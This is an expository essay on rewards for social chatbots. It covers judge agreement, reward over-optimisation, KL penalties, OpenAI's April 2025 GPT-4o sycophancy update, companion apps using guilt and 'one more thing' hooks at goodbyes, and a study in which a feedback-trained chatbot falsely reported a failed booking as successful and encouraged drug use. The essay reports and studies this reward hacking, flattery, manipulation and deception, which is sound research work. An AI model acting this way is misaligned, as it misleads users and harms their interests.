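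Each of the 12 chatbots held 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, and a regression fitted only to people's conversations with the other 11 scored those conversations. The average scores correlated with people's quality ratings at more than 0.7, whereas earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. With only 12 chatbots, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

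Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned against training directly on this score, since the same chatbot writes both sides of the conversation. They recommended using a separate or fixed partner, or adding a discriminator. Their caution was justified, because when Jaques and colleagues used many of the same signals as rewards, people rated every resulting chatbot below the one it started from. Signals that help compare existing chatbots can still be poor targets for training.

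### Judges and reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two raters each approve 90% of replies, they would agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 87% gives a kappa of only 0.28. If each approved half of the replies, 87% agreement would give a kappa of 0.74.

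In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support conversations, a language-model judge gave exactly the same rating as people for 70% of one system's dialogues and 86.7% of another's. Yet weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 for the first system and 0.19 for the second, because people had rated nearly all of the second system's dialogues highly. *ES-MemEval* treats the exact agreement as evidence that the judge is still reasonably reliable. But as chatbots improve, a reward has to distinguish good replies from slightly better ones, and matching people's ratings when nearly all of them are high doesn't show that the judge can do this.

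Several other studies show how much agreement depends on the question. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), judges checked replies in spoken conversations against specific written criteria. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers assistants that use software tools, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) covers conversations about code, and *StoryMI* (2026) covers therapeutic dialogue. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest test to small talk. Students chatted with six chatbots for about 15 turns, on topics including something silly and something on their mind, then rated their own conversations.

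| What the model judged | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply met specific criteria | *Audio MultiChallenge* | Kappa 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Whether an assistant completed its task | *ToolTurns* | Kappa 0.68 |
| Quality of the dialogue with that assistant | *ToolTurns* | Kappa 0.53 |
| Naturalness of conversations about code | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Kappa 0.70 |
| Coherence of conversations about code | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Kappa 0.51 |
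| Progress in therapeutic dialogue | *StoryMI* | Correlation 0.36 |
| Empathy in therapeutic dialogue | *StoryMI* | Correlation below 0.10 |
| Overall quality of students' chats | Mendonça and colleagues | Correlation 0.38 |
| Empathy in students' chats | Mendonça and colleagues | Correlation 0.06 |

The studies' agreement scores can't be compared directly, because some are kappas and others are correlations, and the studies used different judges. Still, agreement is generally higher for narrow, checkable questions than for qualities such as empathy. This supports using rubrics with specific criteria, although a reply can meet all of them and still be tedious.

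The students' ratings were especially hard to predict. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama model, beat both competing teams, but its correlation with the ratings averaged only 0.168 over ten qualities when negative correlations were counted as positive, and 0.12 when they were not. The organisers allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have done better. The test set was also small, with 120 conversations by six students.

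*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) is much more favourable to language models as judges. It reports very high correlations between their judgements and people's on personalised dialogue, with no statistically significant difference between the two. That doesn't prove that models and people are interchangeable as judges, but it does show that poor agreement isn't inevitable.

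A simpler test of reward models is how often they pick the reply that people preferred. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, ran this test on pairs of role-play replies, settling disagreements by a majority vote of three annotators. The best existing reward model was right 70.6% of the time and GPT-5 was right 67.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two of the 17 open models scored below that. On general chat requests, *DualEval* (2026) reports accuracies of 74% and 60% for two reward models, excluding ties.

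Ding and colleagues' own reward model, trained on annotators' rankings of role-play replies, reached 88.3%. This is strong evidence for collecting judgements of the kind of conversation a chatbot will have. The model's lead may partly reflect the team's own standards, because the annotators ranked the training replies by the same criteria the test used. The test also kept only pairs in which the preferred reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other, so choosing between everyday replies would probably be harder.

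Reward models may also get too little training on long conversations. According to *MUSIC* (2025), standard preference data consist mostly of single exchanges or of conversations that differ only in the final reply. Such data contain few examples of a conversation that gradually becomes dull.

### How disagreement limits the score

A reward can't agree with people more than their ratings allow. Suppose each rating is a reply's average appeal plus one rater's personal deviation, and the ratings of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A perfect measure of average appeal would then have a correlation of only √ρ with one person's ratings. If ρ is 0.36, the limit is 0.60. Averaging the ratings of *k* people raises the limit to

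$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For five people, the figure is 0.86. Averaging also explains the high agreement in the 2016 study. Liu and colleagues split their raters into two random groups, and the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. Each group had 11 or 12 people, so by the same reasoning the correlation between two individuals would have been only about 0.6.

Lowe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.63 between raters. If we treat this as a correlation, any model's correlation with their single ratings could have reached at most about 0.79. ADEM reached 0.44, a little over half of that, so disagreement between raters explains only part of the gap between ADEM's result and a perfect correlation.

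Choices between replies have a similar limit, as Meta's experiment with three annotators showed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measured the effect on ratings of individual replies. Professional writers wrote conversations about everyday matters, such as choosing a phone, and models wrote alternative next turns. Five people compared each alternative with the human version on content, style and whether it was a reasonable reply. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.33, and all five agreed only about a quarter of the time.

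A judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human answer 76% of the time when only two of the five people gave that answer, 80% when three or four did, and 93% when all five did. So a judge's accuracy depends partly on how many of the replies in a test are ones people disagree about.

In a separate set of casual conversations, the same kind of judge correlated at 0.57 with people's ratings of whether the content matched. Asking it to explain its verdict lowered the correlation to 0.29. Small changes to a judge's instructions can therefore matter as much as the choice of data.

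Judges' ratings can differ from people's even when people agree with each other. In *StoryMI*, people agreed well on whether a dialogue followed the intended therapeutic method (kappa of 0.79), but the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with theirs.

### Ranking chatbots is easier than ranking replies

ADEM's correlations of 0.44 for single replies and 0.954 for whole systems are more consistent than they look. If the true quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1 and a judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the judge's scores for single replies correlate with true quality at 1/√5, or about 0.45.

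Now average the scores of 400 replies from each of several chatbots. The errors mostly cancel, and their standard deviation falls to 2/√400, or 0.1. If the chatbots' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation across chatbots is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}} \approx 0.95$$

A judge can rank systems well without being any better at assessing a single reply. In a recent example, *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the coherence judge agreed only moderately with people on individual dialogues, but it correctly ranked 84% of the pairs of systems between which people saw a significant difference.

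In the students' test, every automatic measure favoured the chatbot built on Mistral's model, while the students ranked it much lower. More conversations would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain, because averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction.

The correlation across systems is the less useful figure for training, because the reward usually compares replies from the same chatbot to the same message. Random errors in these comparisons are tolerable because they partly cancel over thousands of updates, but if the reward consistently favours flattery or length, each update pushes the chatbot further in that direction. A noisy reward can therefore be safer than a more accurate one with a consistent bias, and a single correlation doesn't show whether a reward's errors are random or consistent.

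### Replies that nobody tested

Researchers usually measure agreement on replies from existing chatbots or people, but training produces new replies and favours those with high scores. Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 tweets for the replies that ADEM scored highest, which is best-of-N selection with a very large N. The average ADEM score rose from 2.75 to 3.93, but people gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

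In one example, someone was getting over a cold. People gave 5 to a reply hoping the cold would clear up soon, while ADEM gave it 2.9. People gave 1 to a reply offering an autographed item, while ADEM gave it 3.9. A reply like the second would hardly ever appear in an ordinary test set, so it would barely affect the correlation, but a search for high-scoring replies still finds it.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) observed a similar failure after reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue everyday conversations, using a judge that rewarded replies for matching the real next line in meaning and information. They had dropped other criteria, such as style, because the judge's scores on them agreed poorly with people's.

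The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became long and too eager to please. Two annotators then compared the chatbot's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair.

| Training | How often annotators preferred the model's reply |
|---|---|
| No further training | 36.5% |
| Judge's score as the reward | 0% |
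| Imitation of the real replies | 47.25% |
| Reasoning first, with a reward for making the real reply more probable | 49.75% |

The judge was as small as the model it trained, and the KL penalty was very weak, so a stronger judge or a larger penalty might have prevented such a complete failure. But choosing criteria that agreed with people's judgement before training wasn't enough to prevent it.

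Tests on existing replies can still help designers choose between reward models. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark, which tests several kinds of preference separately, correlate strongly with how well language models perform after training. Such a correlation can't show that any of the reward models is good enough, though.

None of these experiments trained the same chatbot separately on each of the five families of reward and had the same people rate every version, and such a comparison may not exist. The closest are Jaques and colleagues' tests of separate signals and Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of a judge with imitation, but each covers only some of the families. Results from different studies can't replace such a comparison, because a rating of 3 from someone who read one reply isn't comparable with a 3 from someone who chatted for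 15 turns.

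## What happens when a chatbot is trained hard on its reward?

Training pushes a chatbot toward high-scoring replies, and which ones it learns depends on the training method as well as the reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained the same chatbot on five rewards by two methods, then had people talk to all ten resulting chatbots.

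### Five rewards, two training methods

The chatbot first learned to imitate 109,000 casual conversations from Reddit. It then trained by talking with a fixed copy of itself, with each side taking three turns after an opening line from the data. Saleh and colleagues kept these conversations short because longer ones tended to go off topic.

The sentiment reward used a model that predicts emojis to score how positive a reply was. The question reward went to any reply with both a question word and a question mark. The repetition penalty counted words the chatbot had used in earlier turns, except question words and very common words. The similarity reward measured how close the reply was in meaning to the other speaker's message. The toxicity penalty was the probability that the reply was offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments.

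Word-level training is ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probability of each word. A reply could have up to 30 words, each chosen from 20,000, so it is hard to work out which choices earned the reward. But this network also makes one decision about the reply as a whole. Before writing, it draws a list of numbers, *z*, that shapes the entire reply. Utterance-level training adjusts the probabilities of these lists as well, by minimising

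$$L = -R\,\big(\alpha \log p(z \mid s) + \beta \log \pi(a \mid z, s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the reply's words, *R* is the discounted reward from that point on, and α and β set how strongly each level learns.

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers, who chatted with each chatbot for at least three turns and as long as they liked after that. The table shows their ratings of overall quality, from 1 to 7, and the average length of their chats.

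| Reward | Quality, word-level | Quality, utterance-level | Chat length, word-level | Chat length, utterance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.71 | 2.51 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Sentiment | 2.80 | 2.72 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 | 2.76 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Little repetition | 2.74 | 3.00 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Questions | 2.39 | 3.27 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

With word-level training, the chatbot rewarded for asking questions learned to repeat a single question. It earned more reward than the utterance-level version and had the longest chats in the study, but people rated its quality lowest. They rated the utterance-level version highest, though it was trained on the same reward.

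The two question chatbots, which were trained with different methods, differ by 0.88 points. Changing the reward but not the method changed ratings by at most 0.41 points with word-level training and 0.76 with utterance-level training. The training method can therefore matter as much as the reward. But the published ratings have no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

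A better training method doesn't help if the reward is poor. Utterance-level training was better at raising both the similarity and repetition scores. People liked the less repetitive chatbot more, but they liked the more similar one less. This fits the poor results that See et al. and Jaques et al. had with similarity.

The toxicity penalty reduced swearing from 1.5% of the chatbot's replies to less than 0.5%. But the penalty doesn't apply to inoffensive replies, even if they make no sense. When a user called the trained chatbot an idiot, it answered, "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me."

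### Combining the five rewards

Saleh and colleagues expected a mixture of rewards to be harder to exploit, because the terms sometimes conflict. They put the scores on a common scale and gave repetition a weight of 0.50, questions a weight of 0.25, sentiment a weight of 0.15, and similarity and toxicity weights of 0.05 each.

The mixture of rewards did prevent the worst outcome, because asking the same question every turn would have lost the chatbot points for repetition. With word-level training, the mixture led to a quality rating of 2.89, compared with 2.39 for rewarding questions alone, although the two ratings come from separate rounds.

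Reinforcement learning did little to improve the chatbot overall. The starting chatbot scored 14.27 out of 28 on the sum of its ratings for quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to the user's message. Utterance-level training raised this to 14.49, and word-level training lowered it to 13.84. Chats with the utterance-level version were longer, which Saleh and colleagues took as a sign of engagement, but the chatbot that repeated a single question also had long chats. A more cautious conclusion is that the training made the chatbot more polite and less repetitive without clearly reducing its quality.

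### Why a reward becomes unreliable

A learned reward is most reliable for replies like those it was fitted to. Over-optimisation, where quality falls as the reward rises, begins when training moves the policy towards unfamiliar replies that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising, and training collapsed.

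Not every error has this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected true quality of a reply with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s\,\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_n}$$

where *V*_q is the variance of true quality and *V*_n the variance of the noise. If the variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The gains are half what the score promises, but quality never falls.

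Quality falls only if the reward's errors grow in the direction that training takes. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons people judged, so the reward model learned to favor length. The policy may then write answers longer than any in the data, and the reward keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that quality doesn't always rise and then fall when the reward is imperfect. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every reply does no harm. With other errors, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

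### What the KL penalty does to probabilities

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward is still reliable. For a given conversation, let *p*(*y*) be the starting model's probability of reply *y*, *q*(*y*) the trained policy's probability, *r*(*y*) the reward and *b* the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution

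$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives *r*(*y*) = *b* log(*q*\*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + *b* log *Z*. Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$b\log Z - b\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The term *b* log *Z* does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between *q* and *q*\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore *q*\*.

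Suppose the starting model gives a plain reply with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With *b* = 1, the flattering reply's share becomes 0.1*e*²/(0.9 + 0.1*e*²), or 45%. Halving the penalty to *b* = 0.5 raises that share to 86%. The calculation is the same whether or not the flattering reply's score is correct, so the penalty limits the effect of a scoring error but doesn't correct it.

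*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as a way of updating beliefs. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a chatbot should not always say the same thing. The single repeated question is an example, since every question earned the same reward and the chatbot earned nothing extra for variety.

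### How far best-of-N selection can go

Best-of-N selection also changes the probabilities of replies, but by a limited amount. Rank all possible replies by score, and let *u* be the fraction that score below a given reply. Choosing the best of *N* multiplies that reply's probability by *Nu*^(*N*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor for the replies that get chosen, and the average of log *u* for those replies is −1/*N*, so

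$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this value, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the chatbot is unlikely to draw the same reply twice, as I have assumed by treating *u* as continuous, and too high otherwise.

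For *N* = 4, the number of candidates in Chai's app, the bound is 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). It rises slowly, to 5.9 nats at *N* = 1,000. In the example with the flattering reply, choosing the best of four raises that reply's share from 10% to 34%, an actual divergence of only 0.22 nats. Selecting from a handful of candidates therefore optimizes the reward only mildly. By the same formula, the bound is about 12 nats for Sai and colleagues' search of 470,000 tweets for the replies that ADEM scored highest.

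### When harder training reverses the effect

Training can reduce a fault at first and increase it later. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study replies that endorse a user's false belief. Very light training makes these replies more common if their average reward is higher than that of replies that correct the user. With harder training, the highest-scoring replies matter more than the average.

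In an invented example, half of a chatbot's replies correct the user and half agree. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 99% score 0, but the reward model gives the other 1%, perhaps the most charming, a score of 5, so agreeing replies average only 0.05. With *b* = 1, the formula for the best policy lowers the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 48%. With *b* = 0.5, it raises their share to 97%. A designer who tested only the lightly trained version (*b* = 1) would conclude that the reward discourages agreement.

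Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to people's choices between replies. If people favour replies that agree with the user, a reward model fitted to their choices can learn to do the same. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop agreement becoming more common than in the starting model. In the two-reply example with flattery, the penalty would be the full two points. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it addresses only the one fault the designer has thought of.

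### Measuring the rise and fall

Collecting enough human judgements to trace over-optimisation is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The team then trained policies on the small models and scored the results with the gold one. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

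$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly errors overtake them. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could be trained harder against them before it over-optimised. Reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. These results are from 2022, with GPT-3 models and general instructions, and the exact constants won't carry over to a current chatbot.

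*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve also describes the results of methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

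$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

If *K* is smaller than log *M*, the policy isn't making full use of the data, and if it is larger, further training relies on distinctions that the data can't support. *K* should therefore grow with log *M*, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Taken literally, the rule implies that using 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

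Both experiments use a reward model's score as the ground truth. They can measure how far a small model's scores differ from those of the large gold model, but they can't detect a fault that both models share, such as scoring flattery too highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Rubrics under pressure

Rewards based on written criteria can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies checked the results.

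With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, and this share rose to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Common errors included accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for something the reply only implied. A judge checking whether a chatbot "acknowledges the bad weekend and asks about it" could make the same mistakes.

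On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. But the stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. Judges preferred the model it trained to the model from before training only when they used the rubric, and without it they preferred the earlier model. The trained model's replies covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

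### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This can happen in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

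The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary one, which had been limiting flattery. A made-up example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the ratings reward scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply scores 0.4 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, so training favors flattery.

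OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company hasn't published its weights or an experiment that isolates the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

The update scored well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No test before release measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive.

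The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more informative than it seemed because it came from a source other than those ratings.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, the company committed to adding tests for flattery, treating problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, and giving more weight to hands-on testing even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

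A test for flattery won't detect other odd habits that a reward can produce. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality favoured replies mentioning goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As with Meta's "OMG", the excess shows only across many replies. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward had never applied to them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data.

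### Comparing the remedies

Rewards of all five families have failed under training in at least one experiment. The ones that lasted best were those that developers kept renewing, such as Gul and colleagues' discriminator and Meta's preference models. But renewal has limits. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.11β*d*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. A discriminator can also become too good for the chatbot to learn from, as happened in 2017.

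Conflicting terms work when one penalises what another would encourage, as the repetition penalty did for questions in Saleh and colleagues' work. But the designer has to anticipate the exploit and give the restraining term enough weight, which it apparently lost in the GPT-4o update. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead varies the terms, hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so the policy can't rely on the same criteria every time. Hiding 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best, and a stronger judge's scores on unfamiliar questions improved by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. These gains are modest, but the method needs almost no extra resources.

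A KL penalty can be used without knowing the exploit in advance, so it can help against unforeseen faults. But it also holds back good changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. The penalty's effect also depends on which model the distance is measured from. Nie and colleagues at Meta used a moving average of earlier versions of the policy, so their penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it eventually moved.

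Held-out reward models detect over-optimisation but do not prevent it. A second model scores the policy during training but never supplies the reward, so a gap between the two models' scores is a warning. This works only if the models make different errors. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the weak judge with a panel of models from three companies. A second set of conversations can also give a warning. Meta's failed version 12 scored well on users' conversations but poorly on internal ones. Even a varied panel will miss a fault if all its models share a rubric that omits it.

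The simplest remedy is to stop training early, provided the developer knows when to stop. The training reward doesn't show when, since it peaked at or near the end of all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The chatbot writes replies with the rubric in its instructions, and the program measures how much less probable those replies would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the chatbot learns to follow the rubric unprompted. This signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. But it also depends on the rubric, so it can't show when a chatbot has become more thorough but less pleasant to talk to. To detect that, developers still need people who talk to the chatbot and whose opinions played no part in the reward.

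## Should the reward serve long conversations, satisfied users or users' interests?

Even if a developer could measure exactly how long people chat, how much they like each reply, and whether they are better off a month later, the developer would still have to decide which of these to reward. Someone who has had an awful weekend might chat until two in the morning, enjoy hearing that everyone else was to blame, and wake up tired with the same problem. A reward for long conversations or satisfied users would favor that conversation, though it did the user little good.

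### The case for engagement

Irvine and colleagues at Chai defend engagement as the right goal for a social chatbot. They argue that such a chatbot exists to entertain, and that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. They prefer evidence from users' behavior to the opinions of paid raters, which are subjective and expensive to collect.

On this argument, a chatbot is like any other entertainment. Novelists aren't expected to prove that their readers were healthier a month after finishing the book. If adults enjoy a chatbot and come back to it, they have judged it for themselves, and a developer needs a good reason to override that judgement.

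Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Karan Anand, told CNN (2025) that people could create stories with the chatbots instead of consuming "brain rot" on social media. According to *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, the company now wants to be an entertainment company first and is courting film studios and creators. The strength of this argument depends on what the chatbot replaces, since interactive fiction may be better than scrolling but worse than time with friends.

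Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure that companies often want to optimise. Conversation length is a poor reward even by that standard, since the model that lengthened Chai's conversations most didn't bring the most people back. But the researchers could usually test conversation length in 12 hours, whereas measuring retention took 30 days and required each user to stay on the same system throughout.

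### The case for approval in the moment

Asking users what they think of a reply is more direct than inferring it from how long they stay. People can chat for a long time with a chatbot they rate poorly, as they did with Saleh and colleagues' repetitive one. Users can also show immediately whether they approve of a reply, and for some replies, such as jokes, their approval is nearly all that matters.

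Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a different goal but consider the case for training on immediate preferences credible. On that view, such training produces chatbots that most people find usable and pleasant, while a chatbot trained for long-term well-being might seem intrusive or moralising, and people might stop using it. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for tasks such as summarising and coding.

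They object to rating exchanges one at a time when people seek help with their lives. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. If the chatbot repeats it every few days for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but a rater who sees only one exchange at a time has no reason to mark it down.

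### The case for the user's considered interest

A person's considered interest is what they would want from the chatbot after thinking about how it affects them. Anderson and colleagues compare this with how people choose a mentor or therapist, whom they trust partly for telling them things they don't want to hear.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) endorses something close to this goal. The company says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. After the GPT-4o episode, it also promised to measure long-term usefulness better, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

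In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Chai wanted to raise the same measure, retention. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', since people who benefit will keep subscribing. That is plausible for someone who needs help with lab results, but a person can also return out of habit or attachment. The statement doesn't give the weight of any of these measures in training, so it is evidence of the company's stated aims but not of its reward.

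### Messages that keep people from leaving

Goodbyes are a good test of these goals because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something still to come, to delay the user.

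They found such tactics in 59% of PolyBuzz's answers, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps.

The researchers next tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They could then leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

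| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

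Enjoyment explained none of these increases. The promise of one more thing worked by making users curious, and the other tactics worked mainly by making them angry. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a tactic, about three-quarters of users said again that they were leaving. Many users stayed polite. In another experiment, people exposed to these tactics felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app.

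The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because wishing someone a calm day, as in the comparison, leaves them nothing to answer. A friendly question might also have prolonged the chat. The audit doesn't show that a reward caused the apps' behaviour either. A company's instructions, a character's author or imitation of human dialogue could have produced it.

The experiment does show that a reward for continued conversation would favour a hook such as "one more thing" over a polite goodbye, even if nobody at the company wanted that. At least 77% of users sent nothing after the polite goodbye, so Chai's simplest continuation label would usually mark it as a failure. The label would mark the hook as a success far more often. A designer could prevent this by having the reward ignore everything after a farewell. Of the five apps that used such tactics, Chai used them least often,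 so a company that has published an engagement reward won't necessarily have chatbots that try to keep users from leaving.

### How approval can single out susceptible users

Rewarding approval has its own dangers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst.

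In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

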